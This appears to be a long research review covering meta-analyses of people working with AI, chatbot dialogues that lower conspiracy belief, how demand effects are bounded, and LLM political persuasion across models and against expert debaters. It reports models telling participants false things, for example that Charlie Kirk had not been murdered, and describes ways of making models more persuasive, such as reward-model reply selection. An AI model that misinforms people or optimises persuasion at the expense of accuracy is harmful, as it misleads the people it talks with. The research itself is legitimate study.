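Pooling many studies gives a broader view, though of a different outcome. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effects from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. For their 2026 analysis of 420 papers, which they designed to update itself, AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction. The agents narrowed 15,495 records to 2,403 by reading the abstracts, and then read the full texts to choose the 420. These are the results, with 95% confidence intervals where the 2026 paper gives them:

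| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Both analyses found that AI helps people, but that people with AI do worse than the better of the two working alone. In the 100-question example, a person might score 65 unaided and 74 with advice, while the AI alone would score 80. The person falls 6 points short of the AI because they reject more good advice than bad.

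The second comparison rests on only 171 effects, compared with 1,955 for the first. It is also slightly unfair, because the better of two measured scores is more likely to have been inflated by chance. That could explain some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it.

Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for features associated with larger or smaller benefits. People gained more from AI when it was better than they were at the task, though this held mostly for tasks that involved making a decision rather than creating something. Dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants, perhaps because they put in less effort or because researchers gave them different tasks. A later section covers the quality of their data.

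People also improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. This doesn't settle the dispute over explanations, because the 2026 analysis measured overall performance, which can improve even if people accept more wrong advice. It also left out experiments that used simulated AI or anything other than generative AI, such as simple predictive models. Those rules exclude the meal, maze, student, biography and face-matching experiments, so the analysis contains almost none of the evidence in dispute.

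Vaccaro and colleagues call all these patterns exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap. For example, if studies with explanations also tended to use stronger models, the models' effect could look like an effect of the explanations.

The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers in English, treats gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality as comparable, and leaves out long-term outcomes such as whether people keep their skills. Small studies may have inflated the average. A standard method for estimating how many disappointing studies went unpublished gave an estimate of zero, but that method is not very reliable. Leaving out 49 unusual experiments lowered the average benefit from 0.53 to 0.45, and leaving out 8 in the second comparison shrank the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20.

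The AI agents could also have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had a model from another company check 30 more. Its decisions matched the agents' on 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. These results are encouraging, but the checks were small, and two models can make the same mistake.

### How a stable average can hide disagreement

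The average benefit changed little between the two analyses (0.64 and 0.53), and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. An average can be stable even when individual experiments find very different effects, and in this field they often contradict one another.

The earlier figure of about 93% is a value of I-squared, the share of the variation among results that comes from real differences between studies (heterogeneity). I-squared equals τ² / (τ² + *s*²), where τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects and *s* is the typical error from testing a limited number of people. It would be near zero if every experiment had the same true effect. For the comparison with the better of the two alone, it was 93.8%.

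Because I-squared is a proportion, it doesn't measure how far apart the true effects are. An I-squared of 93% implies a τ of about 0.36 if the typical error is 0.1, and about 0.73 if the error is 0.2. A more useful measure is the prediction interval, the range that should contain the true effect in 95% of similar new studies. It extends 1.96τ on either side of the mean and is usually much wider than the confidence interval, which describes only uncertainty in the average.

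Vaccaro and colleagues don't report τ, but their confidence interval allows a rough estimate. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.041 for the average. The standard error is roughly the spread of the experiments' results divided by the square root of the number of experiments, which is about 21 for 451 experiments. The spread is therefore a little under 0.9, and τ is a little over 0.8. With τ at 0.8, the prediction interval runs from about −1.0 to 2.1. If the true effects follow a bell curve, people would do worse with AI than without it in about a quarter of such experiments.

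The same calculation for the second comparison gives a τ of about 0.6 and an interval from about −1.5 to 0.8. Although the average is negative, a person working with AI would outperform both the person alone and the AI alone in more than a quarter of cases. These figures are approximate because the calculation weights every experiment equally and the real distribution may not be a bell curve.

Adding more experiments makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation in true effects. With a τ of 0.8, two experiments picked at random would have true effects about 0.9 apart on average, which is more than the average benefit. The average may also have stayed stable because better models raised the benefit in some tasks while researchers moved on to harder ones.

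The prediction interval is therefore a better guide than the average to the likely result when a team repeats one of these experiments with a new task and new participants. If the first experiment finds a benefit of 0.5 and the second a loss of 0.3, both could be right. To find out why they differ, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time. For the dispute about forcing, a team could randomly assign people to the meal task or the student task, with or without a first answer, and report how often they accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice.

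## Chatbot conversations about conspiracy theories, and the test for demand effects

The experiments on AI advice measured right and wrong answers, but studies of persuasion usually have to rely on what people say they believe, and people can change an answer without changing their minds. In some of the best-known persuasion studies, people reported believing a conspiracy theory less after a chatbot argued with them about it. Later experiments with other chatbots have found the same, though the original researchers ran most of them. It is harder to establish how much of the change is real and how much comes from participants giving the answer they think the researchers want.

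### The 2024 experiments

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported two main experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described a theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who rated it at least 50.

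Software then randomly assigned 60% of the participants to a conversation about their theory. GPT-4 Turbo received their reasons and rating, with instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. The other 40% had a similar conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

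The unrelated conversations were necessary because ratings can fall without any persuasion. Some people who qualify with a high rating have rated the theory higher than they usually would, so their second rating will tend to be lower. This regression to the mean was small, since belief fell by only 1% in the first control group and 3% in the second, compared with 21% and 19% in the treatment groups. The difference between treatment and control was 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. After the first experiment, 27% of the treated participants rated their theory below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. Ten days and two months later, ratings had not changed significantly from those given just after the conversation.

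Errors in the published data have made some of the exact numbers hard to reproduce. In 2026 *Science*, the journal that published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice alerting readers to possible problems while the journal investigates. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan reports that the paper and its analysis code applied the screening rules differently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis and say its results match the originals in direction, significance and approximate size. *Science* was still evaluating the corrected analysis when the notice appeared.

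Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students got the same result with new participants in two experiments at Dartmouth College. It gives no figures for either experiment.

Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, also tried to replicate the result, using data from a public website where the original researchers let anyone argue with the chatbot. Of the visitors Dollman analysed, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The data came from new people, not from the original study. But the website had no control group, so nobody can tell how many ratings would have fallen anyway. Visitors had also chosen to come to a site called DebunkBot, and some entered theories they did not believe, with 6% giving a rating of 0 both before and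 after.

### Later experiments with other models

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) compared eight versions of the procedure and then ran another experiment with a newer model. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) used the procedure on claims such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of both the shooting in July 2024 that was an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

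Two other experiments varied whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a person. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), participants chose their own theory. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), the theories were about Covid-19. Ballot's team is the only one in this group with none of the original researchers.

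| Experiment | Model | Preregistered | People analysed | Fall in belief (points) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024, two experiments | GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 2,190 | 16.8 and 12.3 | 1.15 and 0.79 |
| Costello and colleagues, standard version of eight | GPT-4 | Yes | 333 (of 1,290) | 10.9* | 0.54* |
| Costello and colleagues, later experiment | GPT-5.2 | Yes | 903 | 13.1 | 0.88 |
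| Rabb and colleagues, antisemitic theories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 1,224 | 13.1 | 0.64 |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 shooting | Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 472 | 7.0 | 0.38 |
| Costello and colleagues, 2025 shooting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 1,042 | 7.5 | 0.37 |
| Boissin and colleagues, AI and "expert" labels together | GPT-4o | Yes | 506 | 10* | not given |
| Ballot and colleagues, AI label only | Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 554 (three groups) | 7.9 | 0.63 |

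The asterisks mark simple before-and-after changes, from experiments without an unrelated conversation as a control. The other figures are differences from a control group.

The effect appeared in every experiment, with models from three companies. The experiment with GPT-5.2 is the closest to a direct replication because it kept the original procedure and control topics. It found an effect of 13.1 points, which is between the two original results. In most of the other experiments, both the topic and the model changed, so the table can't show which models are more persuasive. The one outside team found an effect that was smaller than the original but still clear.

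Changes in points are easier to compare here than standardized effect sizes. The experiments on antisemitic and Covid theories have almost the same effect size, but belief fell by 13.1 points in one and 7.9 in the other. Ballot's published averages suggest the team divided the average change in belief by the standard deviation of the changes, whereas the GPT-5.2 experiment used the standard deviation of the initial ratings. Initial ratings also vary less than usual in these studies because the researchers exclude everyone below 50, so the original effect size of 1.15 looks more dramatic than the 16.8-point drop behind it.

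The eight-version study tested which parts of the conversation mattered. Belief fell about as much when the researchers told the AI to inform instead of persuade, asked it for shorter answers or presented the conversation as a debate. The effect clearly shrank, to 3.8 points, only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning. *Just the facts*, an earlier abstract that listed 1,297 participants instead of 1,290, reported no effect for this version. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so the other features may still matter somewhat. With GPT-5.2, a single tailored message reduced belief about 79% as much as a full conversation.

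Belief fell less after the two shootings, when there was less evidence for an AI to use. After the first, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts and more on advice to be cautious. Conversations still reduced belief by about 6 points more than a list of 15 facts did. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly told people that he had not been murdered, perhaps because its training data ended before the killing. The main analysis included these conversations, and leaving them out made little difference.

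Results on how long the effect lasts are less consistent. The original study found no fading after two months, but Rabb and colleagues estimate that only 49% of the immediate effect remained after about five weeks. Average belief among people who had argued with the AI fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it and was 70.3 at the follow-up, so most of their own drop lasted. The effect shrank mainly because belief in the control group also fell over those weeks.

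### Does it matter if people think the AI is human?

Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. The label made no significant difference. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote comments that showed they thought they had talked to a person, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. However, more than 40% of participants dropped out of each group, slightly more in the "expert" group.

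Ballot and colleagues found that the chatbot reduced belief more when participants thought they were talking to a human (a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training) than when they were told it was an AI. Relative to the control group, belief fell by 13.8 points under the human label and by 7.9 under the AI label. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better because they thought people feel less threatened when a machine corrects them.

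The way the researchers selected participants may explain much of this gap. They excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, about a third of those given the human label, judging by the published figures. Nobody in the AI group could be excluded this way. The people who remained may have been more trusting, and so easier to persuade. On the pessimistic assumption that the 87 changed no more than the control group did, including them would cut the human label's advantage from 5.9 points to about 1.4.

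The difference between the two studies could also be real. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may want a human for health questions, or may have become warier of chatbots by the time of their experiment. A test of the first explanation would randomly assign people to discuss a health conspiracy theory or another kind, use both labels for each kind, and include everyone in the analysis whether or not they believed the label.

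### Why demand effects are a problem for this design

A demand effect is a change in participants' answers caused by their guess about what the researcher hopes to find. Participants in these experiments can easily guess this, because they state a belief, an AI argues against it for several minutes, and then they answer the same question again on the same scale. Someone who wants to be helpful or seem reasonable can move the slider down. If a third of the participants moved it by 15 points for this reason, average belief would fall by 5 points even if no one had changed their mind.

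Random assignment does not rule out demand effects, because only the group that discusses the conspiracy theory gets a hint about what the researchers expect. Participants who talk about cats and dogs have no reason to report less belief in a faked moon landing. The difference between the groups could therefore include both persuasion and compliance.

Several results suggest that compliance is not the main cause. When the AI argued without evidence, belief fell by only 3.8 points, even though the AI still told people that their theory was false and its aim should have been just as obvious. In a similar check by Rabb and colleagues, one group read that the AI had identified their belief as a dangerous conspiracy theory but saw no counterarguments. Based on the published differences, this lowered belief by about 3.8 points relative to the control group, compared with 13.1 for the full conversation.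 Rabb and colleagues conclude that demand effects can't explain their result.

That conclusion is a little too strong. A single message is a weaker hint of what the researchers want than a whole conversation, and calling someone's belief dangerous may make them defensive. People may also need a respectable reason before they concede, and an AI that offers evidence provides one. These two results make it unlikely that demand explains most of the effect, but they don't put a firm limit on how much it explains.

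The effect's persistence is also evidence against compliance. Costello and colleagues, writing about the shootings, think it implausible that participants would still remember what the researchers wanted a month or two later. But asking about the same sentence in the follow-up may remind them. Researchers could run a stronger test by asking about the belief in a survey that seemed to come from someone else.

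The eight-version study came closest to testing demand effects directly, by telling one group in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group and 10.9 in the standard one, and the difference was not significant. This could mean that participants don't respond to such hints, or the warning may have told them little that was new, because people in the standard version could work out the AI's aim from its first message. A hint in the other direction, such as telling people that the researchers expect beliefs to stay the same, would be more informative.

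*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) randomly assigned people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to an AI that argued for or against it. Comparing the two groups also cannot distinguish persuasion from compliance, since either could move people's answers in the direction the AI argues.

### How to put bounds on demand effects

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed a way to bound the size of demand effects. Researchers tell some participants that they hope for high answers and others that they hope for low ones. If these hints are at least as strong as any hint already in the study, the answer people would give without any hint should lie between the two results.

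Here is an invented example for the conspiracy experiment. The numbers are average belief after the conversation:

| Conversation | Hint: researchers expect lower belief | No hint | Hint: researchers expect higher belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the theory | 63 | 65 | 68 |
| About cats and dogs | 77 | 79 | 80 |

Without hints, the conversation appears to reduce belief by 79 − 65 = 14 points. The smallest effect that fits the data assumes that demand pushed the two groups apart as far as the hints could. It is the lowest control figure minus the highest treated figure, or 77 − 68 = 9 points. The largest is the highest control figure minus the lowest treated figure, or 80 − 63 = 17 points. The true effect should therefore lie between 9 and 17 points, so demand could account for at most 5 of the original 14.

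Researchers can also take the midpoint of each row, 65.5 for the treated group and 78.5 for the control group, which gives a single estimate of 13 points. This estimate is correct only if the two hints are equally strong. If the hints had moved the treated group between 55 and 78, the smallest possible effect would have been −1, and the experiment could not have ruled out demand effects as the cause of the whole result.

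The method assumes that people move in the direction of the hint. Some do the opposite, which cancels out part of the average shift. One of the tests by de Quidt and colleagues used the dictator game, in which people decide how much money to share with a stranger. When a hint encouraged them to give more, 180 of 266 people gave more and 7 gave less. Defiance was rare there, but it could be more common among people who distrust official accounts of events.

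### How large demand effects usually are

De Quidt and colleagues applied their method to 11 standard tasks and found bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. They ran seven online experiments with 19,000 people, most of them on Mechanical Turk, according to the World Bank's *more experimenter demand effects*. Reactions were stronger in a dictator game that the same people played with and without a hint, where a hint to give more raised giving by 0.51 standard deviations and a hint to give less lowered it by 0.38.

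In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,254 people on Prolific, using a dictator game, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes toward a group. Some participants learned the hypothesis and others did not. Those who learned it changed their view of what the researchers expected, so the information had registered, but their behaviour, moral judgments and attitudes did not change detectably.

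Other studies have found small demand effects. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies and found that explicit hints about the hypothesis moved answers toward it by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with wide variation. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to distort four classic findings by giving opposite hints to the two groups in each comparison. The hints did not remove or reverse any real difference, in the laboratory or online, but in the larger online samples they could create a small difference where none existed.

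These figures can be roughly converted to points using the eight-version study, where initial ratings had a standard deviation of about 15.6 points. A shift of 0.13 standard deviations would be about 2 points and a shift of 0.21 about 3, so typical demand effects would explain only a small part of a 13-point fall. A shift of 0.51 would be about 8 points, more than the whole effect in the experiments on the two shootings. The 3.8-point fall without evidence is small enough that it could come entirely from demand effects.

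This comparison is only partly reassuring, because none of these tests involved a live conversation with an AI. Participants usually read a sentence or two about what the researchers expected, then answered alone. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI replies to each person's own reasons over several rounds, and refusing to change one's mind may feel stubborn or rude. Repeats of Nass's experiment showed that the evidence for people being polite to computers is weak, but those computers did not argue with participants. A bounding experiment with a real chatbot would need only the six groups in the example above. The same design would suit experiments on political persuasion, where participants can guess the aim just as easily.

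### Expectations and sham AI

Expectations can affect results even when participants have no wish to please the researcher. Someone who believes that a capable AI is helping may spend longer on a hard problem and do better, or may feel that they did well whatever their score. This is like the placebo effect in medicine, in which people improve because they expect a treatment to work. Drug trials control for it by giving the comparison group a dummy pill. An experiment that compares people using a chatbot with people working alone has no such control, so its result combines the effect of the chatbot's help with the effect of expecting help.

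A sham AI can separate the effect of expecting help from the effect of the help itself. Researchers in human-computer interaction tell participants that an AI is adapting a task to suit them when no AI is running. In the medical quiz from the start, people with the chatbot averaged 13 correct answers and people without it averaged 11. Suppose a third group had no chatbot but believed that an AI was adjusting the wording of each question for them, and averaged 11.5. Expectation would then account for about half an answer of the two-answer benefit, and the chatbot's help for the rest. If the third group averaged 11 but said they found the quiz easier, expectation would have changed only how they felt, or what they thought they should say.

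Shams work best for systems that operate out of sight. Participants would notice if a chatbot never answered, so researchers studying chatbots have to keep the system the same and change what people believe about it. The AI and human labels do this, and so does *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, in which people who had been led to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive. Across three of the conspiracy experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with a further fall of about 2 points in belief. However, belief fell by nearly 11 points even among people with fairly low trust. Trust was also not randomly assigned, so something else about people who trust AI may explain the pattern.

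The control group has expectations too. People who sign up for a study of AI and are then assigned to work without it may be disappointed and try less hard, which would make the AI look more useful than it is. Researchers can reduce this disappointment by giving the control group something to use, as the conspiracy experiments did with the unrelated chats. They can also ask all participants beforehand how much they expect the AI to help, so that a team repeating the study years later could check whether its own participants had similar expectations.

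## Political persuasion across language models, and the dispute over personalization

Before arguing, the chatbots in the conspiracy experiments received each participant's reasons for believing the theory. Political campaigns have long hoped that using such information to tailor messages to individuals, which they call microtargeting, makes the messages more persuasive. Experiments with language models seem to disagree about whether it works, but they mostly compared different things. A much larger set of experiments suggests that personal data helps a little. In those experiments, the version of the model people talked to mattered far more.

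### Four experiments on personal data

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements and appeals to suit particular personality traits or values. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 use people's demographic and political details to write to them about political issues. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4, which in some debates was given facts about its opponent. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared tailored and generic messages from GPT-4.

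| Study | Model | Task | Personal data | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | ChatGPT | Rate a message | Personality, values | Messages that did not suit the reader | People rated suitable messages as more persuasive |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 | Read a political message | Demographics, politics | Untailored messages from GPT-4 | No significant difference |
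| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Short written debate | Demographics, political affiliation | Human opponents | 81.2% higher odds of moving toward the opponent's view |
| Argyle and colleagues | GPT-4 | Read a political message | Demographics, party, ideology | Generic messages from GPT-4 | No significant difference |

The two positive results are compatible with the two null ones. Matz and colleagues mostly measured what people thought of a message, and people can admire a message without changing their minds. In the experiments reported in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change their decisions about giving to charity.

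Salvi's main result compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of debating a machine. Without the data, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests the data helped, but it is not a direct test, since chance alone could produce the same pattern.

The 81.2% figure is also easy to misread because it is an increase in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If people had a 50% chance of moving toward a human opponent's view, the odds would be 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812, which is a chance of about 64%, or 14 percentage points higher.

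*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and as part of a "consensus" that personalization is decisive. The two null results alone show no such consensus exists. The paper's experiment can't show whether personalization is decisive, because it personalizes every model's messages.

Argyle's team tested this more cleanly in two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one about immigration and one about politics in school lessons. GPT-4 argued against people's views in a single message or a six-turn conversation. Nearly every version changed attitudes, usually by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but the tailored message did no better than the generic one. GPT-4 had personal details in both kinds of conversation, so only the single messages isolate the effect of those details. The team estimated that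 the experiments could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. Even 1.5 points would be a large difference when the whole effect is around 3.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported three preregistered experiments large enough to detect a much smaller benefit. British adults on Prolific rated their agreement with political statements, discussed the issue with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and then rated the statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues and collected 76,977 responses. According to the version later published in *Science*, these came from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once.

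The team tried three ways of using personal data. In the simplest, the model received the participant's first rating and their written explanation of it. The other two added nine facts, such as age, party and trust in AI, and used them either to train the model or to choose among its possible replies. On average, personal data added 0.43 points (uncertainty interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than 1 point.

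A difference of 0.43 points is compatible with Argyle's null result. An experiment needs about twelve times as many people to reliably detect a difference that small as it needs to detect one of 1.5 points.

The dispute is now partly about how to describe personalization's small effect, estimated at 0.43 in both the preprint and the *Science* version. The preprint presented the limited role of personalization as "contrary to popular concerns", while the *Science* version says that personalization does make AI more persuasive and that even small effects can matter at scale.

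The comparison may also understate the effect of personal data. A chatbot learns about people as they talk, so the comparison measures only the value of knowing things in advance. The data came from a short survey, and none of these experiments tested a model that had read years of someone's private messages.

### Relative and absolute gains

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. Post-training is the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. Both percentages are increases relative to the starting effect, not shares of people who changed their minds. If a conversation moves people by 8 points, a 51% increase adds about 4 points, for a total of about 12. If the starting effect were 2 points, the same increase would add only about 1.

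The 51% matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. The researchers trained a second model, a reward model, to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The 27% is the relative gain from instructing a model to use facts and evidence (10.6 points) rather than simply to be as persuasive as possible (8.3 points).

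Here are the main results on both scales, with the relative gains calculated from the published figures:

| Change | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Ten times more computation in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
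| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.2 | 37% |

The projection for model size is less certain than the figures in the other rows. It extends a trend found across all the models, but the commercial models alone showed no reliable trend. Companies train their models in different, undisclosed ways, which could hide the effect of size.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

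The comparison in the last row of the table separates the effect of changing the model from the effects of changing the participants and questions, which most replications can't do. In the invented medical quiz at the start, the second team changed all three, so nobody could tell which change had reduced the effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in their third experiment, randomly assigned people to different models, including versions of GPT-4o dated August 2024 and March 2025. The two groups came from the same pool of people, discussed the same range of issues and took part in the same weeks.

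The August version had also appeared in the first two experiments, and three other models each appeared in two of the three. These are their effects in points, without any reward model:

| Model | December 2024 to January 2025 | March to April 2025 | April to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.43 | 8.45 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | – | – | 11.80 |
| GPT-4.5 | – | 11.42 | 10.50 |
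| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.70 | 8.10 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 5.92 | – |

The August version of GPT-4o had almost the same effect each time, although five months passed and the list of issues changed. The effects of GPT-4.5 and the two Llama models changed by less than 1 point between experiments. But the March version of GPT-4o moved people 3.2 points more than the August version. Across all the conditions in the third experiment, including those with a reward model, the gap was 3.5 points.

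This is direct evidence that a new version of a model can change the size of an effect on people. If a team repeated a study of the August version with the March version, and both papers said only "GPT-4o", the second team would find an effect more than a third larger and might look for the cause in its participants. Stating the version's date in the methods section would prevent this mistake, at least if the provider does not change the model while keeping the same label.

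The stability of the August version also suggests that these experiments replicate well when the model stays the same. However, the same team ran all three, and some people took part in more than one. An outside team with its own participants and software might see more variation.

The reason the newer version was more persuasive is less clear. The researchers attribute the gap to post-training because they believe the two versions are the same size, but OpenAI has not published the sizes. The versions also differed measurably in how much information they gave. When told to use facts and evidence, the March version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. In general, conditions with more claims per conversation were also more persuasive. The share of claims that the fact-checking software rated as accurate was 12.5 percentage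 points lower for the newer version. Lower accuracy probably did not itself increase persuasion, because telling a Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

The instruction to use facts also helped the March version and GPT-4.5 more than it helped the August version. So the 27% gain from prompting is an average over models that responded differently, and a team that tests a prompt on one version can't assume it will work as well on the next.

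### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Three experiments measured attitudes to British policies, and the fourth measured donations.

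Ordinary Prolific workers moved people by 4.7 points compared with a control group that chatted about something unrelated. The best performers from a persuasion tournament moved people by 7.2 points, and professional fundraisers by 6.9. The strongest human group, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for bonuses. AI moved people by about 13 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

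The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect then rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant and the AI still beat them. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as little and as slowly as a debater. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the estimated difference in persuasive effect between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 1.6.

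The claim that AI is more persuasive than experts therefore depends on the text-chat format as well as the model. The experiment limited message length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The researchers also blocked copying and pasting to keep the human persuaders from using AI text, whereas a real campaigner could paste in prepared answers. Nobody in these experiments spoke or met face to face.

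*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reached a very different answer. It pooled direct comparisons of AI and human persuaders and found no detectable difference on average, with an effect size of 0.02 (margin of error −0.05 to 0.09).

The two results are compatible because the meta-analysis covers older systems. Its search ended in May 2025 and found only seven eligible studies, which supplied 12 comparisons. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four used GPT-4, and three used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the comparisons tested a single written message, which gives an AI little chance to benefit from long, immediate replies.

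An average over several generations of models may not describe any of them. Suppose five studies of an old model each find an effect of −0.1 relative to humans, and one study of a new model finds 0.4. The average is about −0.02, which looks like a tie, although the new model is clearly more persuasive than humans. Hölbling and colleagues looked for differences between models, but they had only 12 comparisons, too few to detect such differences reliably. When they adjusted for several features at once, GPT-3 appeared more persuasive than GPT-4, and they warn that this analysis may fit noise.

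The human persuasion that AI is compared with also varies from study to study. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared AI with a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Beating a short video is different from beating a world-champion debater, even if both papers report that AI beat humans.

### Survey participants and voters

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments run before real elections. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

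The participants were real voters rating real candidates, but a 4-point shift on a 100-point scale doesn't mean that 4% of voters switched sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 still prefers the other candidate. The participants had also agreed to take part, and a campaign can't count on voters to do the same.

Suppose a campaign invites a million voters to chat with its AI and 2% of them do. If the conversation moves those people by 10 points, the average shift among everyone invited is 0.2 points. The campaign might gain more by doubling the number who reply than by switching to a chatbot that is a third more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues similarly argue that for mass persuasion, how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Conversations in their attitude experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and people who aren't being paid may be unwilling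 to talk that long.

Payment does not fully explain why participants kept talking to the models. In the 19-model experiments, people could stop after two turns and still receive the full fee, but they continued for seven on average. They may have found the conversations interesting. However, they had already set time aside for a survey, and people who dislike politics or distrust AI may never have signed up.

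The choice of issues may also have increased the measured effects. For part of their first experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues picked issues on which public opinion was moderate, so that ratings had room to change. In the expert study, the debaters voted for the issues they thought they could argue best. Attitudes to a famous candidate are probably harder to change, which may be why the American election effects were so small.

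Comparisons between treatments should carry over to voters better than the sizes of the effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues got much the same results after weighting their sample to match the British population by age, sex and education. They also cite earlier research in which treatments' effects on crowdworkers correlated strongly with their effects on representative samples. If the comparisons do carry over, the newer GPT-4o would probably persuade voters more than the older one, and personal data would probably still add little, even if every effect were smaller.

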